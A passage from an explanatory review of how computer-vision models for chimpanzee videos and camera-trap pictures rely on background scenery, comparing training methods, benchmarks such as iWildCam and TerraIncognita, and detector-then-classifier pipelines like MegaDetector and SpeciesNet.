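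The main metric is mean average precision (mAP). For each behaviour, the model ranks all the test videos by its score for that behaviour. Each video that shows the behaviour has a precision, which is the share of videos from the top of the ranking down to and including that one that show the behaviour. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If two of four videos show climbing and the model ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83, or 83 on the scale used here. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all 14 behaviours, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones.

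A ranking made without using the videos scores, on average, roughly the percentage of videos that show the behaviour. The researchers' dummy classifier, which uses only how common each behaviour is, scored about 15.

| Network | Trained on | mAP, familiar cameras | mAP, unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Class frequencies only | 14.73 | 14.87 |
| 2D ResNet-50 | Chimpanzee videos | 41.28 | 18.08 |
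| 2D ResNet-50 | Empty videos | 30.03 | 18.27 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Chimpanzee videos | 49.32 | 30.89 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Empty videos | 31.72 | 21.38 |
| MViT-V2 | Chimpanzee videos | 51.54 | 35.29 |
| MViT-V2 | Empty videos | 32.74 | 24.00 |

The 2D ResNet-50 applies its filters to single frames, while the 3D version's filters span several frames and can respond to motion. MViT-V2 is a transformer, which compares patches from across the video with one another.

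Brookes and colleagues summarize these results by dividing each background-only score by the score of the same network trained on chimpanzee videos. Four of the six mAP ratios they report don't match their table.

| Network and cameras | Printed ratio | Recomputed ratio | Ratio after subtracting the dummy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D ResNet-50, familiar | 74.67% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 2D ResNet-50, unseen | 98.94% | 101.1% | 105.9% |
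| 3D ResNet-50, familiar | 66.63% | 64.3% | 49.1% |
| 3D ResNet-50, unseen | 69.21% | 69.2% | 40.6% |
| MViT-V2, familiar | 65.15% | 63.5% | 48.9% |
| MViT-V2, unseen | 68.00% | 68.0% | 44.7% |

The three printed ratios for familiar cameras probably come from the wrong row, because they match a different set of background-only models, which the team trained on artificial backgrounds. (The 2D ratio for unseen cameras looks like the correct fraction upside down.) The team made the artificial backgrounds by covering the chimpanzee in each video with the frame's average colour. Models trained on these did slightly better than models trained on real empty videos, and in their conference poster Brookes and colleagues attribute this to a remaining signal of activity. For example, a flat patch that moves up a trunk still suggests climbing.

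These discrepancies are only about two percentage points. Subtracting the dummy's score matters much more, because a model that had never processed a video would still get about 15 points. At familiar cameras, the 3D ResNet-50 scored 17.0 points above the dummy with the empty videos and 34.6 points above it with the chimpanzee videos, so the background-only model achieved 49 percent of the gain. At unseen cameras, the gains were 6.5 and 16.0 points, or 41 percent. The uncorrected ratio rises from 64 percent at familiar cameras to 69 percent at unseen ones only because the dummy's 15 points are a larger part of both scores there.

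The corrected scores also give a rough idea of what kind of cue the model had learned. The 3D network gained 17.0 points from empty videos at familiar cameras, but only 6.5 at unseen ones. Perhaps 60 percent of the gain therefore depended on particular cameras or visits, and the rest came from features that are about as predictive elsewhere. Little can be learned from the 2D network's ratios at unseen cameras, because it barely beat the dummy whichever videos it trained on.

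### The transformer comparison

Brookes and colleagues conclude that transformers rely less on backgrounds. Their clearest evidence uses a second metric, micro average precision, which pools all the behaviours into one ranking and so gives more weight to common ones. On this metric, the background-only ratio at unseen cameras was 71 percent for MViT-V2 and 84 percent for the 3D ResNet-50. But in mAP the two ratios were nearly equal, and after subtracting the dummy's score, the transformer's ratio was slightly higher (45 against 41 percent).

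The transformer did transfer somewhat better. Its mAP was 16.3 points lower on unseen cameras than on familiar ones, compared with a drop of 18.4 points for the 3D ResNet-50. But neither result measures how much a model relies on the background. Each ratio compares two separately trained models. If a network gets better at recognizing a chimpanzee's posture, its score on chimpanzee videos rises and the ratio falls, even if it uses the background as much as before.

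### Why a predictive background does not prove reliance

The same objection applies to all the background-only scores. They show that the cue is available, but they don't show that a network trained on chimpanzee videos uses it.

An experiment in *Noise or Signal* shows that networks can rely on the same backgrounds to different degrees. The researchers cut out objects from nine classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. With random backgrounds, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 82.3 to 76.3 percent, while that of a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes fell from 89.9 to 75.6 percent. The second network lost more than twice as much accuracy, although both were tested with the same backgrounds.

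Videos of people give similarly direct evidence when the action and the scene conflict. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used altered videos from *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), which place a person doing one action in a scene typical of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard video network's predictions matched the person's action in 11.7 percent of these videos and the action typical of the scene in 26.2 percent. The editing probably made the videos harder to classify, but that alone wouldn't explain why the wrong predictions so often matched the scene.

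The chimpanzee study has no equivalent test, because the researchers scored every model on chimpanzee videos with their original backgrounds. They could have run the normally trained models on the empty videos and counted how often the models still reported climbing. In slides for a conference talk, Brookes and colleagues show one example suggesting that a model can report climbing from the background alone. A model scored a video 98 percent for travel and 83 percent for climbing, and its heat map highlighted the background instead of the chimpanzee. For the background alone, the scores were 81 and 63 percent. But this is a single video, and the researchers don't specify in the slides whether the same model produced both pairs of scores.

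There is some reason to expect models to rely on the background here, because the labels cover whole videos. After a chimpanzee walks out of view, the remaining seconds show only background but still carry the behaviour label, so ordinary training already includes some training on the background alone.

Brookes and colleagues exaggerated this effect by adding empty frames to the training videos. When they added as many empty frames as there were original ones, MViT-V2's micro average precision fell from 70.5 to 64.1 at unseen cameras but by only 0.4 points at familiar ones. When they added 32 times as many, it fell to 48.3 at unseen cameras, slightly below the background-only model's 50.0. At that level, only about 3 percent of the training clips included any of the original chimpanzee footage. Researchers who tested only at familiar cameras could easily miss the harm from adding a moderate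 number of empty frames.

### Subtracting the background during training

The researchers then used the empty videos to try to reduce this reliance. One network processes both videos in a pair and turns each into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier then trains on the difference:

z = z_chimp − (1 − α) z_empty

At the start of training α is 0, so the network subtracts the background features in full. α rises to 1 by the end, when it subtracts nothing. Suppose one feature responds to tree trunks and is 5 in both videos, while another responds to raised arms and is 3 with the chimpanzee and 0 without. The classifier gets 0 for the trunk and 3 for the arm at the start, 2.5 and 3 halfway through if α rises steadily, and 5 and 3 at the end. It therefore has to learn from the arm before the trunk becomes available.

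| Method | 3D ResNet-50, familiar | 3D ResNet-50, unseen | MViT-V2, familiar | MViT-V2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.32 | 30.89 | 51.54 | 35.29 |
| Background features subtracted | 52.82 | 36.31 | 53.83 | 39.04 |
| Background features added | 53.57 | 39.17 | 53.49 | 38.09 |

When α increased steadily, subtraction raised mAP at unseen cameras by 5.4 points for the 3D ResNet-50 and 3.8 for the transformer. It didn't help the 2D network, which did better when the team subtracted the empty video's pixels directly. Subtracting pixels made the other two networks worse.

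It is less clear that subtraction worked by making the networks ignore the background. Scores also rose at familiar cameras, where the background is a useful cue and ignoring it should lower scores. The 3D network's generalization gap narrowed only from 18.4 to 16.5 points. Training on pairs also exposed the networks to twice as much footage, and the changing subtraction may have helped just by making the training data more varied. A good control would be to subtract the features of an empty video recorded at a different camera, which would keep the extra footage and the variation but no longer remove the right background.

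### Adding the background also helped

For the last row of the table, Brookes and colleagues took the opposite approach. They froze a trained chimpanzee model and a trained background-only model, joined their features and trained a small classifier on the combination. At unseen cameras, the 3D ResNet-50 gained 8.3 points, more than it had from subtraction, and the transformer gained 2.8.

This suggests that the background can help predict behavior as well as cause errors. Brookes and colleagues point out that trees go with climbing, paths with travel and termite mounds with feeding. These links also hold at new cameras, and the network trained on chimpanzee videos had apparently not fully used them.

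But other explanations are possible. Combining two networks often improves accuracy even when both trained on the same data, and the team didn't try combining two chimpanzee models. The combined classifier also receives the empty video at test time, so it could use those features as a reference to work out what the chimpanzee has changed. That would be closer to subtracting the background than to using it as evidence. The background-only model provides better evidence that some cues transfer, since it beat the dummy by 6.5 points at cameras it had never trained on.

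### When context is legitimate evidence

Unlike a species label, a behaviour label can partly describe the animal's surroundings. A chimpanzee can't climb without something to climb, and walking is movement relative to the ground. Braszczok, Brookes and colleagues (2026), in *The PanAf-SBR Dataset*, trained and tested a model on chimpanzee videos in which they had blacked out everything except the apes. The model had to locate each ape as well as recognize its behaviour. At withheld cameras, mAP fell from 49.7 to 28.1. Average precision rose by 18 points for "being carried" but fell for most other behaviours. Some of the loss may come from the blacked-out videos looking unnatural. For example, the score for interacting with the camera fell from 44 to nearly zero, and it isn't obvious why that behaviour would depend so heavily on scenery.

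Context also helps when an object is hard to identify by itself. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that not every link between object and background is spurious. In one example, a model labels a tightly cropped car "plug" but identifies it correctly in the full picture. In another, it recognizes a cropped apple but labels the full picture "tennis ball". Their method makes one prediction from the object and another from the full picture, then keeps the one with the higher weighted confidence.

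Context helps a model if its link to the correct answer holds where the model will be used. Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, tested this with camera-trap pictures of 103 individual lynx. One network identified the lynx from its appearance alone, with the background removed. Another estimated the location from the background, and the system then favoured lynx last recorded nearby. Adding the background raised overall accuracy from 52.5 to 57.1 percent, but lowered it from 19.1 to 17.2 percent for lynx at locations where they had no training pictures. Supplying the location as data worked better than estimating it from the background. Lynx tend to stay in the same area, so the cue is usually reliable, but it is least reliable when an animal has moved, and these moves are often what ecologists most want to know about.

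Beery, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Context R-CNN*, made the strongest case for using context from a camera's own history. Their detector draws a box around each animal and names the species, and it can also use up to a month of other pictures from the same camera, which need no labels. Software first runs a detector over those pictures and stores the features, time and position of what it finds. For each possible animal in a new picture, the network compares the animal's features with the stored ones, gives the most similar stored features the most weight, and adds their weighted sum to the animal's features before naming the species.

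On withheld cameras, this raised mAP from 37.9 to 55.9 on Snapshot Serengeti and from 56.8 to 76.3 on Caltech Camera Traps. (For a detector, mAP also requires the boxes to be in the right place.) Much of the benefit came from having several views of the same animal. With the long-term memory alone, pictures from within a minute raised the Serengeti score to 50.3, and extending the memory to a month raised it to 55.6. When the researchers left pictures without animals out of the memory, the score fell to 53.9 and false alarms increased. An object that stays in the same place all month is unlikely to be an animal, and similar information might have helped the models that the Texas fountain fooled.

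Context R-CNN looks up what the new camera has recorded, so it doesn't apply one camera's mix of species to another, as a classifier that has learned "A means coyote" would.

The model can still repeat its own mistakes. Beery and colleagues examined its 100 most confident detections in Serengeti pictures that people had labelled empty. In 97, it had found a real animal that the labellers had missed. The other three showed the same tree, which it had labelled a giraffe. The researchers warn that one confident mistake stored in the model's memory can influence later detections at that camera.

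A background cue can predict behavior at new cameras and still be a poor basis for monitoring changes in that behavior. Suppose chimpanzees feed in 60 percent of the videos from cameras near termite mounds, and a disturbance reduces this to 30 percent. A model that infers feeding mainly from the mound will still label about 60 percent of the videos as feeding, because the mound is still there.

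## iWildCam: training methods meant to ignore location

Brookes and colleagues could subtract the background because they had an empty video for every chimpanzee video. Many projects have only labelled pictures and a record of which camera took each one. Some general training methods use that record to discourage a model from learning rules that hold at some cameras but not others. Researchers have tested several of these methods on iWildCam, the series of datasets that began with the 2018 challenge.

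### The pictures and the test sets

The most widely used version of iWildCam started as the training data for a 2020 contest, described in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020). *WILDS* divided those pictures into its own training and test sets. The *WILDS* version has 203,029 pictures from 323 locations in several countries. Biologists sometimes placed more than one camera at a location, according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*. The busiest location supplied 8,494 pictures, but the median is only 194. There are 182 labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of the pictures.

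| Set | Pictures | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 |
| Validation, familiar cameras | 7,314 | Some of the same 243 |
| Test, familiar cameras | 8,154 | Some of the same 243 |
| Validation, unseen cameras | 14,961 | 32 others |
| Test, unseen cameras | 42,791 | 48 others |

The WILDS team assigned cameras to the training and unseen sets at random and kept each burst of pictures together. The familiar-camera sets use different days from the training set. The team also removed test pictures of any species missing from the training set, which avoids the problem Schneider and colleagues had with geese in Alberta.

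### Why accuracy and macro F1 disagree

The baseline was a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Cameras | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, validation | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Unseen, validation | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| Familiar, test | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| Unseen, test | 71.6 | 31.0 |

Which group of unseen cameras was harder depends on the measure. The gap is 4.1 points in accuracy and 16.0 in macro F1 on the test sets, but 19.8 in accuracy and 11.4 in macro F1 on the validation sets.

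Empty pictures probably explain much of this, because they are usually easier to label and make up a smaller share of pictures from the unseen validation cameras than from the unseen test cameras. Suppose a model labels 95 percent of empty pictures correctly everywhere, but its accuracy on animals falls from 65 percent at familiar cameras to 43 percent at unseen ones. If 35 percent of pictures from familiar cameras are empty, compared with 55 percent from unseen cameras, overall accuracy falls only from 75.5 to 71.6 percent. Macro F1 would fall much more, because it counts "empty" as one label among many. But the two test sets also contain different rare species, which could account for part of the macro F1 gap.

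Some of the 16-point gap could also come from the test cameras being harder. A better comparison would add some pictures from the test cameras to the training set and measure how much the score on those cameras' remaining pictures rises. The WILDS team did this for some of its other datasets but not for iWildCam, because random assignment should make the groups of cameras about equally difficult. Yet the two groups of unseen cameras differ by 6.4 points of macro F1. Part of that difference comes from using the validation cameras to choose the model, but a different random draw of 48 test cameras could probably have changed the 16-point gap by several points.

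### How the methods work

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, lowers the average loss over all the training pictures. The other methods also use the camera labels. In the formulas below, Rₑ is the average loss on pictures from camera e.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that call for the same final classifier at every camera. In practice, it multiplies the model's scores by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty wherever a small change in w would lower the loss:

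minimize Σₑ [Rₑ + λ(∂Rₑ/∂w)²], with w = 1

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability of "coyote" whenever the background is brushy. If 90 percent of the brushy pictures at one camera show coyotes, changing w would not help there, so the slope ∂Rₑ/∂w is zero. If only half of the brushy pictures at another camera show coyotes, the model is overconfident and the slope is 0.88. The penalty then pushes the model to rely less on brush.

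CORAL, short for correlation alignment, makes the features look statistically alike at different cameras. For each pair of cameras, it penalizes differences in the average features μ and in their covariances C, which measure how the features vary together:

penalty = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) tries to lower the loss at whichever camera has the highest. Each camera has a weight qₑ, which grows faster when its loss is high:

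qₑ ← qₑ exp(ηRₑ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The model then trains on the weighted loss Σₑ qₑRₑ. With the WILDS setting of η = 0.01, if two cameras started with equal weights and had constant losses of 2.0 and 0.5, their weights after 100 updates would be 82 and 18 percent.

IRM and group DRO can both fail to penalize a model for using the simplest kind of background cue. In the earlier example, camera A had nine coyotes for every deer and camera B had the reverse. A model that recognizes each camera's background and gives a 90 percent probability to the more common animal there has the right probabilities at both cameras, so the IRM penalty is zero. Its loss is also the same at both, so group DRO does not give either camera more weight. Group DRO could penalize this model if the groups were combinations of species and camera, because the loss on deer at camera A would be high.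 CORAL would penalize it because features that identify the camera have different averages at A and B, but it would also penalize features that identify coyotes.

IRM has a related problem when the species mix varies between cameras. The best guess for an image like the murky picture in the earlier example then depends on the camera, so no single classifier is best everywhere, even with the background erased.

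### Scores on iWildCam

The WILDS team compared these methods with ordinary training, and with a version of it that gave every label equal weight.

| Method | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 |
| Equal weight for every label | 42.2 | 26.2 | 16.0 |

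IRM has the smallest gap between scores at seen and unseen cameras, but it also produces by far the worst model. A project that chose a method by its gap would pick the one that does worst at unseen cameras, so the score at those cameras has to be the first criterion.

CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points at the unseen test cameras but scored 0.4 points lower at the unseen validation cameras. It may have helped a little, though three runs on one set of 48 cameras aren't enough to establish that. The gap between its scores at familiar and unseen test cameras was smaller than with ordinary training, mostly because it scored lower at familiar cameras.

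These results may be somewhat unfair to the special methods. The team chose the learning rate and similar settings for ordinary training and reused them for IRM and CORAL, tuning only the strength of the penalties. Each update used 16 pictures, which come from only two cameras at the benchmark's default of eight per camera. Eight pictures give a very noisy estimate of how a network's features vary together. The team also suspected that its estimate of the IRM penalty was biased for cameras with few pictures. IRM's score of 15.1 therefore partly reflects the difficulty of applying the method to 243 cameras with very different numbers of pictures.

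### TerraIncognita and well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares nine training methods on seven image datasets, tuning the settings separately for each method. One of the datasets, TerraIncognita, contains 24,788 of the Caltech pictures, taken by four cameras and sorted into ten classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on pictures from three cameras and tested on the fourth, using each camera as the test camera in turn.

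They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test camera, and repeated the whole study three times. Across all seven datasets, they trained 45,900 networks. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 models. The table gives the average accuracy on TerraIncognita.

| Pictures used to choose the model | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
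| Held-out pictures from the training cameras | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| A withheld training camera, each in turn | 46.2 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 42.5 |
| Pictures from the test camera | 52.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point, averaged over the seven datasets, under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their baseline partly to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and colour shifts. They conclude that earlier papers had often compared the other methods with weak baselines, not that those methods can never help.

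Four cameras are too few to rank methods that score so similarly. Ordinary training scored 57.9 percent at the easiest camera and 37.6 percent at the hardest. Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different cameras, was 9.8 points better than ordinary training at one camera and 2.4 points worse at another.

### Choosing a model on familiar or unseen cameras

On TerraIncognita, using pictures from the test camera to choose among the 20 models raised the score of ordinary training by 5.5 points. No change of training method raised it that much when models were chosen with held-out pictures from the training cameras. Choosing with test-camera pictures requires labels from the new site, but the gain suggests that the 20 models often included one that transferred better, and that the held-out pictures did not identify it.

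Choosing settings by withholding a training camera lowered the score for ordinary training from 47.2 to 46.2. With only three training cameras, this means choosing the settings that worked best for networks trained on two cameras and tested on the third. iWildCam has enough cameras to withhold 32 for validation. On the WILDS data, choosing settings on those cameras instead of familiar ones raised macro F1 at the unseen test cameras from 29.8 to 31.0 and lowered it at familiar cameras by only 0.2. The improvement is about as large as the variation between training runs.

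*Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, which makes it hard to know whether a change to a model has helped. It recommends choosing models separately for accuracy and macro F1. The two measures ranked the validation and test cameras in opposite orders, so the best model on one measure could easily do poorly on the other.

### Scenery or species mix?

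A change in species mix can lower a model's score even if the model recognizes each animal as well as before. Suppose it labels 80 percent of ocelots correctly and mistakes 1 percent of other pictures for ocelots. If ocelots make up 10 percent of the pictures, its F1 for them is 0.85. If they make up 1 percent, the wrong ocelot labels outnumber the correct ones and F1 falls to 0.57, without any effect from the background.

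The model's guesses can also reflect the training mix. If only the mix has changed, someone who knows the new one can correct the probability of each species s:

new probability ∝ old probability × (share of s at the new camera / share of s in training)

Applying this correction at the unseen cameras, with the true shares from the labels, would show how much of the gap comes from the model having learned the wrong mix. WILDS doesn't report this test. In its closest comparison, every label had equal weight in training, which lowered macro F1 by nearly five points at both familiar and unseen cameras and left the gap at 16.0. That is evidence against a simple bias towards common species, but equal weights don't match the mix at any real camera.

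Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They cut animals out of the training pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other training cameras. One version used backgrounds from any camera, while the other used only cameras that had also recorded that species, so an elephant could be pasted onto another savanna but not onto a Guatemalan forest.

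| Training of ResNet-50 | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Pasted only where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Pasting animals onto any background raised the score by only 0.6 points at familiar cameras but by 4.5 points at unseen ones. It did not change how many pictures of each species the model trained on, so a better match to the species mix can't explain the gain. More varied training pictures could have helped, but they would probably have raised the familiar-camera score more, unless losing a useful cue there offset the benefit. This is better evidence that background cues cause errors at new cameras than Beery and colleagues' cropping experiment, which also enlarged the animals. A gap of 12.4 points between familiar and unseen cameras remained, so either pasting did not fully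 remove the cue or other changes, including the species mix, account for much of the gap.

Restricting the backgrounds added another 1.8 points at unseen cameras. Gao and colleagues attribute this to some features of a place being useful everywhere. The exact arrangement of trees is misleading, but savanna is good evidence against a forest animal, especially when the animal is blurred. In the earlier example, cameras A and B had both recorded both species, so restricted pasting could still break the rule "A means coyote".

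They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which some location features really predict the answer and others seem to only because there are few training cameras. Let K be the extra error at new cameras from using no location features at all. With D training cameras and p location features, a model trained on the original pictures has an expected extra error of at least

K(1 − D/p), when D is less than p

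The bound holds even with unlimited pictures from each camera, so only more cameras can lower it. Randomizing every location feature adds an error of K regardless of the number of cameras, D, while randomizing only the misleading ones lets the error fall towards zero roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. Real networks aren't linear, but the result gives a reason why methods that try to remove all information about location can do worse than ordinary training.

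### Larger pre-trained models

Most of the progress on iWildCam since 2021 has come from larger pre-trained models. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match about 400 million web pictures with their captions, can label pictures zero-shot, without further training, by comparing them with species names. It does this poorly on iWildCam, so researchers fine-tune it on the camera-trap pictures.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model in the ordinary way, and it scored 55.6 at familiar cameras and 43.5 at unseen ones, compared with 46.5 and 30.2 for their ResNet-50. The gap narrowed by 4.2 points, from 16.3 to 12.1, while the scores themselves rose by 9.1 and 13.3 points. The CLIP model still scored slightly lower at unseen cameras than the ResNet-50 did at familiar ones. Restricted pasting raised the CLIP model's scores to 56.6 and 45.5, a smaller gain than for the ResNet-50.

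*Accuracy on the Line* found that scores at familiar and unseen cameras rise together across many iWildCam models, close to a straight line. A method has therefore improved transfer specifically only if its unseen-camera score is above that line. Gao and colleagues report that restricted pasting put the ResNet-50 above the line, while general changes to the pictures only moved models along it. The methods meant to ignore location were also above the line, but most had lower unseen-camera scores than ordinary training.

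Fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pre-training, and several methods try to prevent this. One, known as WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) × pre-trained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) instead keeps CLIP's original task, turning each species label into a caption for the model to match with the picture. With a large CLIP model, it scored 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at unseen ones. *AutoFT* (2024) automatically searches for the loss function and settings that do best on a small validation set from outside the training conditions. It beat the caption method by 6.0 points at unseen cameras, scoring about 52, the highest in this section. Some of that gain may come from using the unseen validation cameras more effectively.

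Recent papers are harder to compare. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests a method that preserves the pre-trained model's behaviour on four sizes of CLIP, but it reports accuracy. In the WILDS baseline, the gap in accuracy was only a quarter of the gap in macro F1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (May 2026) compares several methods on a smaller CLIP model. Its own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the network's internal activity into individual features, had the highest macro F1 at unseen cameras. WiSE-FT, which averages the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, did best at α = 0.8, where the average is mostly the fine-tuned weights, as one would expect when the pre-trained model knows little about the task. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports a good result on iWildCam,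 but only for the familiar-camera test.

Researchers have also trained models on unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* compared such methods and found that they had limited success.

### Whether the large models had already trained on the test pictures

CLIP's training data could include some iWildCam test pictures, because the Wildlife Conservation Society's pictures are public and OpenAI has not released the list of pictures it used to train CLIP. CLIP's poor zero-shot scores suggest that it had not memorized the pictures together with their species names. But it could still have learned what a place looks like from pictures without useful captions, which might help after fine-tuning.

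Models trained on other versions of iWildCam pose a more definite risk. The WILDS test pictures came from the 2020 contest's training set, so their labels were already public. The 2021 contest's training set has 203,314 pictures from 323 locations, almost exactly the size of the whole WILDS collection, and WILDS adopted the corrections made for that contest. Anyone who starts from a model trained on either contest's data is probably using one trained on pictures from the supposedly unseen cameras. Removing those cameras' pictures before training would avoid this, as would testing on unpublished pictures from new cameras.

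## Cropping out the background: MegaDetector and SpeciesNet

The training methods meant to make models ignore location did little to improve scores at new iWildCam cameras. Many camera-trap projects use a simpler remedy and crop out most of the background before classifying the image. A detector draws a box around the animal, then a classifier identifies the species from the crop.

### Finding an animal before naming it

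The detector is usually MegaDetector, which finds animals, people and vehicles but doesn't name species. Dan Morris developed the first five versions while at Microsoft, and more than 80 organizations now use the model, according to Microsoft's user guide, *MegaDetector*. Microsoft's *Model Zoo* dates the first public release to 2018 and lists version 6, from 2024, as the current one. Version 5 had about 140 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Version 6 is a family of networks with between 2.3 million and 76 million parameters, and the smallest runs on an ordinary laptop.

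Finding "an animal" should transfer better than naming a species, partly because the word means the same thing everywhere. Projects in Idaho and Namibia share few species, but boxes from both can train the same detector. A classifier can learn each species only from the places where people have photographed it. The background is also less useful to a detector that gives every species the same label, since scenery that never changes can't reveal where in the frame today's animal is standing. (It can still help a little, since animals often follow the same path.)

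Broad training data matters too. *Standing on Open Shoulders*, also by Fergus, compared two detectors on 21,640 British pictures. MegaDetector 6 found about 97 percent of the animals, while a fine-tuned detector from DeepFaune, a set of open models for European wildlife, found 84 percent. The comparison may have favoured MegaDetector 6 because an earlier version of it drew most of the reference boxes, but Fergus reviewed every picture by hand and added 180 animals that the earlier version had missed.

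### Whole pictures, crops and erased backgrounds

In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) compared whole-image classifiers with classifiers for cropped images on a very large dataset with many rare species. Cropping improved macro F1 by around 25 percent, and they found the same improvement on a large public dataset and a smaller benchmark. They expected cropping to help because classifiers have trouble with small animals and lose accuracy outside the ecosystems where they were trained. The overall gain doesn't show which of these problems cropping reduced.

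Cropping can make an animal much larger in the image the classifier receives. Suppose an antelope is 200 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, and the classifier accepts images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph leaves the antelope about 22 pixels wide. If the software first cuts out a square 280 pixels wide around the antelope, it ends up 160 pixels wide, about seven times larger, and the crop removes most of the background.

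Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, came closer to separating the two effects. They trained each of three networks on whole pictures, on MegaDetector crops, and on crops from which another model, Segment Anything, had erased the background. Cropping raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on pictures from New Zealand and 5 points on pictures from Central Europe. For the Caltech pictures that Beery and colleagues used in 2018, Vyskočil and Picek also reported results separately for familiar and unseen locations. The table gives averages across the three networks.

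| Input | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 |
| Crop | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 |
| Crop with background erased | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 |

Cropping cut the gap by more than half. It also reduced error by 45 percent at unseen locations but only 28 percent at familiar ones, as we would expect if it removed a cue that misleads at new locations. In the 2018 test, by contrast, cropping reduced error slightly more at familiar cameras. The 2018 comparison is stronger because it used nine unseen cameras. Vyskočil and Picek used the validation pictures, which include just one unseen camera. They also suspected that MegaDetector had been trained on some of their datasets, so the cameras in their test may not have been new to the detector.

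Erasing the background left inside the crops did not narrow the gap further. The animal is about the same size in crops with and without this background, so if the background had caused much of the remaining 13-point gap, erasing it should have helped. But Segment Anything often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, and these failures could have hidden a benefit. The comparison also tests only the background inside the crop, not the much larger amount outside it.

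A better experiment would change size and scenery one at a time. Researchers could replace everything outside the box while leaving the animal at its original size. They could also give the classifier the whole picture at a high enough resolution that the animal has as many pixels as in a crop. The first change should narrow the gap if scenery is the problem, and the second should narrow it if the animals' small size is. Breaking down results by animal size is less informative, because cropping gives small animals the most extra pixels and also removes the most scenery around them.

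The iWildCam pasting experiment by Gao and colleagues resembles the first of these tests, since it changed the background without systematically enlarging the animals. Its gain at unseen cameras was far smaller than the gain from cropping in Borneo. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large part of the gain from cropping probably comes from enlargement.

### Photographs from the web

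Another way to weaken the link between animals and places is to train on pictures from many more places. *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images* (Shepley, Falzon and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of striped hyenas, rhinoceroses and pigs from Flickr and iNaturalist, where people upload pictures from all over the world. The team trained a separate detector for each kind of animal and tested it on Snapshot Serengeti. These detectors reached a mean average precision of 82 to 89, compared with 39 to 67 for detectors trained on camera-trap pictures from other projects. The detectors improved further when camera-trap pictures made up 5 to 10 percent of the training data.

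Varied backgrounds are only one possible reason. The rhinoceros detector was trained on about 1,500 web photographs, while the one it was compared with was trained on 300 camera-trap pictures. The pig datasets were similar in size, but the researchers had searched the web for warthogs as well as wild boar, and the Serengeti's pigs are mostly warthogs. Three of the four camera-trap pig datasets came from Australia, the United States and Europe, where wild pigs are boar or feral pigs. The striped hyena comparison is the fairest, with 425 web photographs against 524 camera-trap pictures, but the web photographs may still show the animals more clearly.

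Varied backgrounds can also be easier to get when the task is narrower. AIhub's *wildlife researchers train ai to better identify animal species in trail* (2025) describes a model for bighorn sheep that reached almost 90 percent accuracy with 10,000 training pictures. It did about as well at new sites in the same region as at its training sites, as long as the training backgrounds were varied enough.

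### How SpeciesNet chooses an answer

SpeciesNet, which Google released as open software in 2025, uses the two-step design to identify animals worldwide. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 65 million pictures and has 2,498 categories. On projects withheld from training, it found 99.4 percent of the pictures that contained animals. It named a species 83 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent of those names were correct, so it gave the right species for about 78 percent of the animals.

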